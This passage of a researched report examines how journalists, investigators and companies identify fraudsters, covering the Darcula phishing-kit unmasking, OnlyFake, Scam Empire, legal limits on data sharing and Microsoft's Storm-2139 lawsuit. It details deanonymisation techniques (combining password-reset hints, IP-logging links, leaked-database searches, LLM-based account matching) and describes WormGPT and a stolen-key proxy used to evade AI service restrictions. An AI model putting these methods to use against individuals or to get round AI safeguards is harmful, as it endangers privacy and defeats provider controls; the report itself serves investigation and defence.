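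Romania extradited Nazarenko to the United States in September 2025. In February 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud involving identification documents and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. Prosecutors dropped the other six counts against him, according to RIA Novosti's *Украинский мошенник попросил суд в США выслать его в Молдавию или Румынию* (2026), which cites court papers. In June the judge ruled that the year he had already spent in custody was enough punishment, Law360 reported.

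The money suggests that OnlyFake produced more documents than the minimum of 10,000 that prosecutors cited. At $15 each, 10,000 documents would have brought in $150,000. To reach $1.2 million at that price, it would have had to sell 80,000, and more if many customers got bulk discounts. Some of the difference could come from a rise in the value of the cryptocurrency he received.

Payments could also help identify OnlyFake's customers. In 2024 a United Nations panel of experts told Nazarenko that North Korean IT workers had used his documents to get jobs under false names, and he refused its request for information. If investigators have the site's sales records, they could match each forged document to the wallet that paid for it. An exchange could then search its files for the invented name and find the account the buyer had opened with it. The wallet that paid for the forgery might lead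 to another account, which the buyer had opened with a real passport.

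## What can amateur investigators and journalists see?

Resistant AI followed OnlyFake's alleged administrator through forum posts, without access to anyone's customer files. Most amateur investigators and journalists work similarly, using open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is investigation based on publicly available material such as websites, social media, registers and leaked data. They can't force a bank or web host to identify a customer, so they look for a place where a fraudster's criminal identity overlaps with a private one.

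### Methods and their legal limits

Usernames and email addresses are good starting points because people keep the same ones for years, as Silk Road's operator did. Paid services such as OSINT Industries check which websites have an account for a given email address or phone number. They also collect the password-reset hints that sites display, such as the last two digits of a phone number. Sites hide different digits, so an investigator can sometimes combine the hints to recover most of the number.

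Passive DNS databases record which network addresses a domain name pointed to in the past, and archived WHOIS records still contain names and phone numbers from before registrars hid them. A Word document usually stores its author's name in its metadata (information about the file itself). Most social networks delete metadata from uploaded files, but Telegram does not, according to Gundersen, Husebye and colleagues (2026), journalists at the Norwegian public broadcaster NRK who published their methods.

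The law differs between countries, but some methods are clearly riskier than others.

| Method | What it may reveal | Usual legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for reused usernames, emails and phone numbers | Other accounts of the same person | Lawful |
| Reading old domain records and public blockchains | Past owners, payments | Lawful |
| Searching leaked databases | Phone numbers, passwords, addresses | Uncertain, because the data is stolen and personal |
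| Watching a scammers' chat group under a false name | Methods, boasts, careless screenshots | Mostly lawful, though it may break the platform's rules |
| Talking to scammers or buying from them | Working habits, payment details, a network address | Lawful up to a point; helping with a fraud is a crime, and payments can break sanctions |
| Breaking into a scammer's computer or account | Almost everything | A crime in most countries |

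Good intentions are usually no defence to breaking into a computer. Norwegian law punishes anyone who gets into a computer system by unauthorised means, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes no exception for computers that belong to criminals. The law on leaked data is less clear. European data protection law requires countries to provide exemptions for journalism, but a hobbyist who collects strangers' phone numbers can't be sure of qualifying.

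### Darcula: from a server address to a name

In December 2023 people in Norway and many other countries began to receive text messages about parcels waiting at the post office. The links led to fake postal websites that asked for card details. Employees of mnemonic, a Norwegian security company, clicked on one of the links and studied the page it opened. The page sent everything a victim typed to a "room" called "admin" on the scammers' server. The researchers requested access to the room, and the server granted it. They then watched the names, addresses and card numbers of hundreds of people arrive, character by character.

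An error message in this feed contained the word "Darcula". On Telegram, the researchers found a user with that name who gave technical support for Magic Cat, a phishing kit (ready-made software for running fake websites). They reached a real name in six steps:

1. A network address at Alibaba Cloud seemed to have a role in administering Magic Cat. Old records showed that a certain domain had used the same address in December 2022, and the domain led to an account on GitHub, where programmers share code.
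2. The GitHub account's record of changes contained a Gmail address.
3. An Apple account connected to that Gmail address had a phone number ending in 89. So did Darcula's Telegram profile.
4. The researchers sent the Gmail address a link that would record the network address of anyone who clicked on it. Somebody clicked, from the same address they had seen in Magic Cat.
5. Password hints and an old email address from the domain's archived pages gave them all but three digits of a Chinese phone number. They searched leaked databases for the 1,000 possibilities. One hit belonged to an Instagram account with the Gmail user's username and picture.
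6. An old domain registration with that phone number included a full name. The same name appeared as the author of Word manuals that Darcula had posted on Telegram.

The researchers considered the first step weak because cloud companies reassign addresses. The digits in the third step would match by chance about once in 100 times. The click is better evidence, although the address probably belonged to a VPN, whose other customers may have shared it.

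The Word manuals were probably the decisive clue, because they came directly from Darcula's account and didn't depend on any of the earlier steps. If the GitHub account had belonged to a stranger, it would almost certainly have led to a different name than the one in the manuals. The manuals alone would have been much weaker evidence, because a document can record the name of whoever first set up the computer.

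NRK, which had been investigating in parallel, connected more than 50 online identities to Darcula. NRK also obtained a copy of the man's identity card, and a source who specialised in China confirmed that he owned the phone number. Gundersen and colleagues do not explain how the source confirmed this. It might be the hardest step for an amateur to repeat lawfully, since telephone companies don't normally disclose who owns a number.

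Two of mnemonic's steps are legally debatable. The company broke no password to enter the admin room, but the scammers clearly hadn't meant to let outsiders in, and the data belonged to victims. The emailed link is easier to defend, because any web server can log its visitors' addresses, but it relied on deception. The company reported its findings to several law enforcement agencies in January 2024.

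NRK also needed to show that particular victims had lost money to Magic Cat. A victim typically gave the scammers a code that the bank had sent by text message, which let the scammers add the card to a digital wallet. The reporters compared the code, date and time on the victim's phone with a copy of the scammers' records. A match is unusually firm evidence linking a victim to an activity cluster, and the reporters needed a company's help in only one case, where the victim had deleted the message.

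### What followed the unmasking of Darcula

In May 2025, NRK showed the man's face but named him only as Yucheng C. The reporters reasoned that scam victims would not recognise his full name, because he didn't use it in the fraud. He never answered their questions, although a person who claimed to have worked with him contacted them. Magic Cat went offline for a time, and Yucheng C. deleted his Telegram account.

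Norway's postal service then reported 347 attempted frauds to the police, who dropped the case in December. The same month, Google sued in New York and, according to Gundersen and colleagues, cited NRK's findings seven times. SC Media's *Google hits Darcula cybercrime operation with lawsuit* reports that Google's civil complaint alleges that Yucheng Chang led the group and accuses two dozen others.

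Google received more than 5,000 complaints about Darcula scams from users of its messaging app between September and November 2025, well after the unmasking. NRK's data listed the aliases of more than 600 people who had bought licences for Magic Cat, and naming the developer removed none of them. heise online's *Phishing network around "Darcula" exposed for scam text messages* describes Darcula as the maker of the kit and does not suggest that he handled stolen card data himself. Similarly, the people behind RedVDS supplied many frauds but may have known little about each one.

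AI had only a small role in the early scams. Infosecurity Magazine's *Darcula Phishing as a Service Operation Snares 800,000+ Victims* lists generative AI for customised messages among the features the kit gained as it developed. According to heise online, scammers can also use the kit's AI to help fake websites. The dates suggest that the scammers had collected most of the nearly 900,000 card numbers in NRK's data before these features arrived. None of the clues that identified Darcula came from his use of AI.

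### The scammer who gave lessons

NRK also pursued a Magic Cat seller, x667788x, whom the reporters called x66. He posted constantly on Telegram about his own scams. He normally hid personal details, but he left a Thai phone number visible for a couple of seconds in one video. A local researcher found that the number belonged to a profile named "Kris" on the messaging app Line. The profile picture showed a young man in a car with a starry ceiling.

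A reverse image search found the same picture on the Instagram account of a man who spent time in China and Canada. NRK investigated him for two months, ordering Canadian vehicle records and checking who owned a dog park in Vancouver, but the picture remained the only firm link. The reporters then noticed a warning on his profile that other people were misusing his photos, and concluded that the scammer had stolen this one.

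They went back to x66's posts and found a screenshot of an Instagram conversation with a Thai woman. She followed an account with the same profile picture and the display name Kris. Scammers often steal profile pictures, so a shared one is weak evidence, but this time there was more. Kris and x66 had posted identical photos of a Bangkok restaurant on the same date. A TikTok account with Kris's username also showed a phone with the same unusual sticker as x66's, and a sticker is much less likely to match by accident.

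NRK suspected that Kris shared the x66 account with his friend Ken, who had a tattoo that matched one in a video posted from the account.

Meanwhile, the reporters had enrolled in x66's paid course for scammers, posing as a fraudster from Latvia. Their editor let them lie about their identity but forbade them to send scam messages. They also had to reveal who they were and put their findings to x66 before they left. They stalled by asking beginners' questions, and the course lasted four weeks. It cost about 13,000 kroner, and a week's licence for Magic Cat cost another 1,400. NRK justified the payments as tiny compared with the money already in the trade.

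x66 apologised for a late reply by sending a screenshot from the video game Counter-Strike. The reporters recognised one player's tiny profile picture, which showed a man on the bonnet of a yellow sports car, because it had also appeared on Kris's Instagram.

After the reporters revealed themselves, x66 denied being Kris or Ken, and somebody deleted Kris's Instagram account almost immediately. NRK took this to mean that x66 controlled the account or was in direct contact with whoever did. The timing supports that conclusion a little less strongly than NRK suggests, because the reporters had also sent their findings to Kris's phone number just before they left Bangkok.

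### WormGPT's author

In 2023, sellers advertised WormGPT, an AI chatbot, as free of ChatGPT's restrictions. Unit 42 says it could write fluent messages for phishing and for scams that impersonate a company's executives or suppliers. Subscriptions cost from tens to hundreds of euros. AI is more clearly central to this case than to the others in this section.

In *Meet the Brains Behind the Malware-Friendly AI Chat Service 'WormGPT'* (Krebs on Security, 2023), the journalist Brian Krebs identified the man behind WormGPT as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. The old handle "ruiunashackers" seems to have been an important clue, since it is among the tags on Security Boulevard's republished copy of the article.

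Morais then confirmed much of the story. He told Krebs on Security that he had done only 30 to 35% of the work, that other programmers were contributing and that about 200 customers had paid. Some of them wanted to write phishing messages and ransomware, and he said he was adding restrictions. His estimate of his own share is hard to check and was in his interest. His admission that he ran the service is more credible because it was against his interest.

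WormGPT shut down soon after the article appeared, which Information Security Buzz attributes to the exposure. Later services reused the name but ran on other models. The article named WormGPT's maker but did not connect him to any particular fraud. To do that, an investigator would have needed to know what the 200 customers did with their subscriptions.

### Scam Empire: a leak from inside

The people who identified Darcula and x66 had to infer who was behind an alias, but reporters in the Scam Empire investigation started with the scammers' own files. According to Qurium's *Scam Empire FAQ*, an anonymous source gave Swedish Television about 1.9 terabytes of data from two groups of call centres, one in Georgia and the other working from Israel and several European countries. The Georgian files alone included some 20,000 screen recordings and more than 20,000 hours of phone calls. Civil.ge's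 *Journalists Expose Global Scam Operating out of Tbilisi* also reports footage from cameras in the office corridors.

The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, coordinated the work. Qurium (2025) says that 90 journalists from 32 organisations spent six months on the files and uncovered scammers' real identities. The call centre agents had used false names with victims, but their employers needed to know who they were in order to pay them.

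OCCRP also found from the files that 81 investment brands served a single operation. A customer of one brand would have had no reason to connect it with the other 80, and an outside investigator would have had to link them domain by domain.

The two groups had taken about $275 million from at least 32,000 people since early 2021, or roughly $8,600 per person. Nine days after the first stories appeared, OCCRP's *Scam Empire Investigation Spurs Official Probe in Georgia* (2025) reported that Georgian prosecutors had opened an investigation.

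AI seems to have played a small part. Affiliate marketers found victims through advertisements with fake celebrity endorsements, and human agents then scammed them by phone. Coconote's *Investigation of Scam Call Centers* (2025), a set of machine-generated notes, mentions a deepfake of Elon Musk in one advertisement. This is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to rule out AI use entirely.

Journalists can't plan on a leak, and the source may have broken the law to provide one. American courts have protected reporters who published illegally obtained recordings if the reporters had no part in obtaining them, but not every country does. Reporters also have to consider the source's motives, because a business rival or an angry employee could hand over genuine files and leave out the ones that would incriminate a friend.

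### A ZachXBT case that reached a court

ZachXBT is a pseudonymous investigator who traces stolen cryptocurrency and publishes the findings. In December 2025 the Brooklyn District Attorney's Office announced the indictment of Ronald Spektor. Prosecutors allege he stole nearly $16 million from about 100 customers of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase by posing as its support staff. According to SQ Magazine, ZachXBT, Coinbase and the security company Flashpoint helped identify him and trace the assets, much of which went through mixers and gambling sites.

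*Brooklyn man charged with stealing $16 million through cryptocurrency scam* (Galindo, 2025) reports that Spektor allegedly used the handle @lolimfeelingevil to boast about his exploits and recruit others. Anyone could have seen those boasts and followed the payments on the blockchain. Coinbase had records that outsiders lacked, and its chief legal officer said the company had helped identify the perpetrator and the victims.

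It is therefore hard to say how much ZachXBT's work mattered. Plausibly, public evidence tied the thefts to the alias and company records helped tie the alias to a person, but the prosecutors have not described it that way. None of the published accounts mentions AI. Impersonating a support agent by phone or message works without it, and Spektor's alleged mistake, bragging under a persistent handle, is an old one among online criminals.

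### Evidence that survives deletion

When the NRK reporters revealed themselves, x66 deleted the messages from the course, but the reporters already had copies. They had also saved more than 40,000 messages from seven Telegram groups, using a program that gave each message its own ID.

The standard guide to this kind of work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN human rights office developed with the University of California, Berkeley. It is for people who investigate war crimes and human rights abuses, but most of its advice applies to fraud investigations. An explanatory article, *Berkeley Protocol* (2025), lists six phases: online search, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis.

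Preservation means keeping material in a form that others can trust. AFCEA's *The Berkeley Protocol* lists among its principles a documented chain of custody, a record of who has held an item and what they did with it. A screenshot of a scammer's post is poor evidence because anyone could have edited it. It is better to save the whole page, note the address and time, and compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A court can then check that the file is the one the investigator collected. The Protocol itself, published by OHCHR, warns that courts can't treat information as reliable if investigators collected or preserved it unsoundly.

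A hash can't show that the page was true to begin with, so verification is a separate phase. Verifying one of Darcula's manuals would include checking that the file came from his account, that its metadata was consistent with that of other files and that its instructions worked on Magic Cat. NRK might have saved two months by asking early on whether the scammer had stolen the picture of Kris in the car, which it found on another man's Instagram account.

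The Protocol also covers investigators' digital, physical and psychological safety. For the scam course, the reporters used a freshly installed computer, a VPN set to Singapore and a phone without a SIM card. They later confronted Ken by phone, and he then sent them a photograph of a hand holding a pistol, with other guns, and threatened to beat them up. They stopped trying to meet the suspects in person.

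PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) argues that journalists need their own protocol. That seems right for fraud reporting, because the Berkeley Protocol is about preparing evidence for a tribunal, and a tribunal usually doesn't test the evidence behind a published accusation.

### Language models that identify anonymous accounts

Most of the work described so far took weeks of human attention. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how much of it a language model can do. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The researchers then gave each summary to an AI agent that could search the web and asked it to identify the person.

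The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly declined to guess for the rest. It identified 67% of all the people correctly (its recall), and 90% of its answers were correct (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

A second experiment matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model extracted biographical details from each account. A search then found the 100 accounts most similar to each profile, and a stronger model chose among them. With the confidence threshold for making a guess set so that 99% of guesses were correct, the system identified 45% of the people. An older method that compared fixed lists of attributes, such as cities and employers, identified 0.1%.

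These people were easier to find than most scammers would be. They had openly linked their accounts, so they had little reason to hide, and their posts described their real lives. A scammer playing a lonely doctor gives false details about work, family and home. The method might work better on scammers' conversations with each other, where people like x66 chat about games, restaurants and cars. The researchers used models such as GPT-5.2, and newer models may also work better.

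An amateur could run the tool on all 600 or so aliases in the Magic Cat records for less than $2,500. But many of those people may have no public profile to find. Suppose, for illustration, that only 30 of the 600 have one. If the tool finds half of those 30 and gives a wrong name for 2% of the other 570, it produces 15 correct names and about 11 wrong ones. The same tool would look far more precise in a test where everyone had a profile.

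Lermen and colleagues studied this problem using Reddit users whose histories they had split into two artificial accounts. They estimated that their method could still find about 9% of users at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That precision would require the method to name a wrong person for at most about one in a million accounts without a match, but the researchers had only 5,000 such accounts to test. Even if the method made no mistakes on those 5,000, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, and then more than 98% of the names would be wrong, so the estimate is too uncertain to rely on when accusing anyone.

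A wrong match could also be hard to refute, because the person named would have the job, home town and hobbies the model used to find them. Those details can't confirm the match, so an investigator needs evidence the model didn't use, such as a payment or a phone number.

Scammers can use the same technique to identify a witness or an anonymous source like the one who leaked the Scam Empire files. Lermen and colleagues kept their code private for fear of misuse. They doubted that AI companies could block such attacks, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching.

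### What outsiders can do that companies can't

NRK followed a trail from Norway to China and Thailand without needing a court order or a treaty request. It chose its own targets, investigated them for more than a year and shared data with reporters in France and Germany. It could then publish a face, which an AI vendor with the same evidence might have withheld.

That freedom can help companies too. Google's lawsuit against Darcula had a named defendant, but a month earlier Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Google could identify the people behind a rival phishing kit, Lighthouse, only as 25 "John Does". In June 2026 Google sued the makers of Outsider, a kit that uses AI platforms to build fake websites. Сизов (2026) reports that Google did not know their real identities either. The FBI blames Outsider for at least 3.87 million stolen cards and an estimated $1.9 billion in losses.

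A company with Google's resources may fail to identify one fraudster while reporters identify another, because the first made fewer mistakes. Darcula posted manuals with a name in them, and x66 filmed a phone number. Outsiders depend on such errors much more than banks do, because banks check even careful customers' identities. Published investigations therefore show how careless fraudsters get caught, and reveal little about those who keep their real and online identities separate.

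Outsiders also have to ask for any account records they need. The Norwegian bank SpareBank 1 SMN agreed to check NRK's data against its own systems and found suspicious payments on many of the cards. One card was charged 50,000 kroner in 12 transactions within ten minutes. The bank gave the reporters an anonymised list of amounts and shops, which showed where stolen money went but not who had spent it.

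AI makes some of the work easier. NRK translated its 40,000 Chinese messages by machine, had a Chinese-speaking colleague explain the slang, and used ChatGPT to suggest brands for the clothes and jewellery in scammers' photos. The team still pursued only two main targets in a market with hundreds of aliases.

Publishing someone's name doesn't bring them to court. Spektor lives in Brooklyn, within reach of the prosecutors who charged him, while Darcula's developer seems to be in China. OCCRP's *Experts Say Google's Recent Scam Lawsuit May Have Limited Impact* quotes a cybersecurity expert who thought the Outsider lawsuit could help seize servers within reach but was unlikely to disrupt the wider trade.

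## How are the separate views joined into a name?

The NRK reporters learned what had happened to some stolen cards only because a Norwegian bank agreed to check its own files. Most of the evidence about a fraud is in files like these, and the law limits what their owners can share with each other. Companies can volunteer some information and civil courts can order them to disclose more, but obtaining the scammers' messages usually takes a criminal investigation.

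### What technology companies can volunteer

In the United States, the main limit on what companies can share is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote with email and rented computer storage in mind. A company covered by the Act generally can't volunteer the content of communications to anyone. It can give customer records, such as names, payment methods and login addresses, to another private company unless its privacy policy or another law prevents it. But it can't volunteer those records to an American government body except in special cases, such as an emergency.

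So a messaging company could, in principle, tell an AI vendor the name on a scammer's account more freely than it could tell the FBI. Because the restriction covers only American authorities, a US company can also choose to give foreign police customer records, though not messages.

Exceptions also let a company disclose content to protect its own rights or property, to prevent death or serious injury, or with the consent of the sender or the recipient. The consent exception is useful in fraud cases because the recipient is normally the victim. If the victim agrees, the messaging platform can hand over the conversation, although it doesn't have to. No victim can consent to the disclosure of drafts that the scammer wrote with a chatbot and never sent.

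It is not settled whether the Act covers conversations with a chatbot, which is neither an ordinary messaging service nor an ordinary storage service. OpenAI acts much as if it does, since its published policy requires a search warrant before it gives American police the content of a user's chats.

Because of these limits, companies mostly exchange indicators, as WhatsApp presumably did when it tipped off OpenAI about the Poipet network. Suppose a messaging company sends an AI vendor a phone number that a fake investment adviser used. The vendor finds an account registered with that number, sees that four other accounts share its payment card, and sends back their phone numbers. The messaging company finds that two of them belong to other fake advisers. Both companies now know about a larger cluster than either had found alone, but they still don't have a reliable name, and nobody has asked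 the card's issuer, which may have one.

A tip also has limited use in court. Prosecutors normally need the original records and someone who can vouch for them, so they have to formally request what a company may already have told them informally. They also have to be careful about asking for more, because if a vendor searches its users' chats on police instructions, a judge may treat the search as the government's own and exclude evidence found without a warrant.

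European companies, by contrast, need a legal basis under the GDPR for any use of personal data, including sharing it. Preventing fraud can qualify as a legitimate interest, but the GDPR sets stricter conditions for data about criminal offences. A European company therefore takes a bigger legal risk by telling another company that a customer is a scammer than by sharing a domain name.

### What banks can volunteer

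American banks must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, generally when at least $5,000 is involved. It is illegal for a bank to tell the customer, or almost anyone else outside the government, that it has filed a report. If a private party subpoenas the report, the bank has to refuse. The main purpose of this secrecy is to avoid warning suspects.

The secrecy covers only the report, not the transactions behind it. Suppose Ben and Carla, the two mules in the invented payment chain, had American accounts. Ben's bank couldn't tell Carla's bank that it had reported him. But under section 314(b) of the Patriot Act, the two banks could register with FinCEN and then tell each other about the mules' payments if they suspected money laundering. The law protects them from being sued for sharing this information, and it also covers cryptocurrency exchanges that have to run anti-money-laundering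 checks. The exchange could tell the banks that someone had bought stablecoins in Carla's name, and perhaps that someone had used the same phone to open accounts for other people.

AI vendors, hosting companies and registrars can't join these exchanges. Other American privacy rules let a bank disclose customer information to prevent fraud, so a bank may be able to legally give a mule's name to OpenAI. But the bank would do so without section 314(b)'s protection and would gain little, because the vendor can't return the money.

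FinCEN's database collects reports from different banks, and many American investigators can search it without a subpoena. A detective who looks up Ben may find reports from six banks, none of which can see the others' reports. AI vendors have no similar duty to report fraud, so the database usually won't show which chatbot account produced the messages that persuaded Tom to pay.

### Suing an unknown defendant

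A company can sue unknown defendants in an American federal court by calling them "John Doe". The two sides normally have to confer before either can demand documents, which is impossible if one side is unknown, so the company asks the judge for permission to send subpoenas early.

In *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-10*, a 2017 case, a judge let Microsoft subpoena the telephone and internet company AT&T because Microsoft had met four conditions. The defendants were real people or organisations who could be sued, Microsoft had tried and failed to identify them, its claims would probably survive an early attempt to dismiss them, and AT&T's records were reasonably likely to help identify the defendants. The last condition means that a plaintiff needs a lead, such as a network address, before it can use a subpoena to find a name.

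A subpoena often produces only another lead. In *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* (2023), Amy Hogan-Burney, then a manager in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, and the litigator George Ramsey describe how Microsoft subpoenas one company, gets an email or messaging address, and uses it to decide whom to ask next. Outside the United States, Microsoft relies on international and informal requests. The work takes many months, and Hogan-Burney and Ramsey acknowledge that it doesn't always produce a name.

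If scammers rent a server from an American cloud company, a civil plaintiff can get the renter's account details but generally not the victim lists stored on the server, because the Stored Communications Act has no exception for civil subpoenas. The plaintiff may therefore know who paid for the server without being able to prove what that person did with it.

Courts can act fast. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) is a public notice to five unnamed defendants in a case about two pieces of malware. Microsoft filed its complaint under seal on 10 June 2026, and by the next day the judge had granted early subpoenas, a temporary restraining order and permission to serve the defendants electronically. Microsoft told the defendants it was seeking an order to isolate and preserve material associated with their domains. That would help avoid a loss of evidence like the one in the RedVDS case, where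 hosts may have deleted evidence when they shut the machines down.

If the defendants don't respond within the deadline, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*, a botnet case, a court granted one in 2021 and made a temporary ban on the defendants' activities permanent. The defendants were still unidentified, but this outcome is a success for a company that mainly wants to take control of domains.

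Asaf Lubin and João Marinotti argued that Microsoft used these lawsuits to interfere with hackers and showed little interest in litigating the merits. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey replied that judges examine sworn evidence, that Microsoft repeatedly notifies the defendants, sometimes in their own language, and that the defendants can come to court at any time. This is a good defence of seizing a domain, because the evidence about what the domain does is mostly technical, but it is a weaker defence of naming a person. When a defendant fails to appear, an American court generally accepts the factual claims in the complaint as true, so a mistaken name may never face a serious challenge.

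### Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit against the network it calls Storm-2139 is the best public example of a civil suit that identified the people behind misuse of an AI service. The case was about sexual images of celebrities made with stolen access to AI models, not scams. But fraudsters also use stolen keys and relays, so investigators would face much the same difficulties in a fraud case.

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited content, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). The keys were for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft said in the complaint that it didn't know exactly how the defendants had obtained all of the keys, but in a later account of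 the investigation it said the customers had left them exposed on a public platform.

The defendants allegedly ran two pieces of software. One, called de3u, let people request images without writing code. The other was a reverse proxy, a relay that passed each request to Microsoft with a stolen key attached. The relay also logged the prompts and saved the images to a rented Amazon computer in Virginia. Because the account details belonged to the owners of the stolen keys, Microsoft had to investigate the people who ran the relay.

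On 19 December 2024 Microsoft sued ten John Does in Virginia. It argued that the court had authority partly because the defendants used .org and .net web addresses, and the organisations that manage those domains are in Reston, Virginia. The Amazon computer was another link to the state. A scam website with a .com address might give a plaintiff a similar argument, because the company that manages .net also manages .com.

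The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, and the case became public on 10 January 2025. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes how people on forums the company was monitoring then began to guess who the John Does were. One anonymous poster joked that "Fiz", one of the defendants, had leaked his first name, Arian, on the programming tools Git and Replit. Another post linked to a LinkedIn profile. Others published personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers.

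The lawyers also got emails from people who seemed to belong to the network and wanted to blame other members. One, sent the day after the case became public, said that a man called "drago" was the person the lawyers were looking for and that all his information was public. Another described a chat server, a website that sold Azure keys and a proxy with more than 3,500 users, and listed several handles, including "asakuri".

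On 27 February, ten weeks after it first sued, Microsoft asked to amend its complaint to name Arian Yadegarnia ("Fiz"), Alan Krysiak ("Drago"), Ricky Yuen ("cg-dot") and Phát Phùng Tấn ("Asakuri"). The complaint describes 13 people in all.

| What Microsoft disclosed | Number of people | Alleged part in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Name, alias and apparent country | 4 (Iran, Britain, Hong Kong, Vietnam) | Built or ran the tools |
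| State of residence, with the name withheld | 1 (Illinois) | Had access to the proxy software |
| Alias and apparent country | 1 ("Sekrit", Austria) | Associated with a website the network used |
| Alias only | 4 | Generated abusive images |
| Apparent country only | 3 (Argentina, Paraguay, Denmark) | Got unlawful access, but apparently made no prohibited images |

Microsoft named none of the seven people it described only as users. People who run a service need domains, code repositories and a way for customers to find them, and often keep these for months, while a user can leave little more than an alias and some prompts. In fraud cases, the same method would probably identify the people who sell tools to scammers more often than the scammers who write to victims.

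Microsoft dropped its claims against the person in Illinois to avoid complications if there were a criminal case, but kept the right to sue later. In its announcement, the company said it had also identified someone in Florida and was withholding both names because of "potential criminal investigations". It said it was still preparing to refer the case to the authorities. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* describes the investigations as "pending", which is stronger than what Microsoft wrote.

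In the complaint, Microsoft credits "investigation and discovery" for what it learned about Fiz, Sekrit and the person in Illinois. Discovery would mean records that other companies had to disclose. Microsoft doesn't explain how it matched any alias to a name, or whether it learned a name from the emails and forum posts or only used them to confirm one.

The published clues about Fiz vary in strength. The de3u code was in a GitHub account called "notfiz", which is good evidence that Fiz controlled the code. Programmers' names can end up in the records that Git keeps of their changes, much as Darcula's Gmail address did, so the forum joke was plausible. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it may have had the account's sign-up details without needing a subpoena, but it hasn't said whether it used them. The LinkedIn profile adds little, because anyone could have found or created one with the right first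 name. It had no posts or followers and listed a degree course that lasted from 2006 to 2026.

The emails came from people with a strong reason to shift the blame, so their accusations deserve little weight on their own. Unreliable tips like these are often most useful for deciding where to send the next subpoena, because a handle or chat account that a tipster provides is easy to check. Microsoft could have subpoenaed the chat company for the account's email address and login records, then compared them with the proxy's records.

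The lawsuit probably produced these tips because it gave the defendants something to fear. A quiet ban would have given them less reason to inform on each other. The advantage of suing might be smaller against a scam compound, where workers live under guard and can't easily write to an American law firm.

No final outcome of the lawsuit seems to be public. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists the case without a result. The Storm-2139 entry in Microsoft's case history, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, mentions the seizure of domains but no judgment, damages or arrests. Of the four people named, only Krysiak appears to live in a country with a working extradition treaty with the United States.

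Other Microsoft lawsuits did precede arrests. In November 2024 the company seized 240 domains from a group that sold phishing kits under the name ONNX, and in February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced Abanoub Nady and other members of the group to two to three years in prison. Microsoft seized 338 domains from RaccoonO365 in September 2025, and Nigerian police arrested people linked to it that December. In both cases the police where the suspects lived were willing to act, which a lawsuit in Virginia or New York can't guarantee.

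### Warrants and treaty requests

Criminal investigators in the United States can get nearly everything a technology company has kept, but they need stronger legal grounds for more revealing records.

| What investigators want | What they need |
|---|---|
| To stop a company deleting records it already has | A letter, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed once |
| A customer's name, payment method, login times and network addresses | A subpoena |
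| Other account records, such as whom the customer wrote to and when | A court order based on specific facts that show the records are relevant |
| Prompts, messages and files | A search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that they contain evidence of a crime |

The letter is the cheapest of these and could be the most important in AI-enabled fraud, because API logs may disappear quickly. In the earlier example, the vendor had probably deleted the gang's messages before the court order arrived. A letter sent as soon as the victim went to the police might have saved the most recent ones.

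But the police have to know where to send it, and the victim usually can't tell them. Unless the vendor has spotted the fraud itself, investigators usually learn which AI service a gang used from a seized phone, a card statement or something a suspect says.

A case that Forbes reported in October 2025 shows how this can happen. It concerned child abuse material rather than fraud, and involved what Forbes called the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI for a user's data. A man suspected of running dark-web sites told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and shared some harmless prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. Investigators then asked OpenAI for the account details of whoever had typed them. OpenAI provided some data, but the investigators seem to have identified the man mainly from what he told the agent about his life.

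Fraud investigators could try something similar by sending a vendor the exact text of a scam message and asking which account produced it. The vendor would have to search the conversations of many innocent users. American judges have disagreed about comparable demands, such as warrants for the details of everyone who searched for a particular address. The request would fail if the scammers had edited the message or if the vendor had already deleted the conversation.

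Such requests were rare until recently. OpenAI reported that it received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information about 132 accounts. These figures cover all types of crime worldwide. The number of requests has probably grown in the two years since, but the figures suggest that the great majority of fraud investigations at the time did not use chat records.

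Investigators also need help from foreign authorities when the company or the suspect is abroad. If Indonesian police want the prompts behind the Date Bait scam, their request normally has to pass through officials in both countries, and then an American court has to issue a warrant. This process often takes many months.

Some arrangements are faster. Since 2018, American warrants have covered data that US companies store abroad. Britain and Australia have agreements that let their authorities send orders for serious crimes directly to American companies, as long as the orders don't target people in the United States. Since August 2026, an authority in one EU country has been able to order a service provider in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The EU rules cover services that let users communicate with each other or that mainly store data for them.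 Messaging apps and hosting companies clearly qualify, but it is less clear that chatbots do.

### The $129 million impersonation case

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced the charges. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI of any kind. The AI in this case allegedly imitated people's voices and faces. None of the three men has been tried, and what follows is the prosecutors' account.

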